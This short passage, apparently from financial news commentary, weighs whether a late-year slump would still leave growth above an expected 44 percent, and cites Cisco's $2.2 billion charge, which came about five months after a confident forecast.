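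If the slump did not begin until the last quarter, growth would still exceed the 44 percent that analysts expected before August. An earlier slump would make the forecast badly wrong, and Cisco's experience suggests that the warning could be short. Cisco took its $2.2 billion charge only about five months after making a confident forecast.
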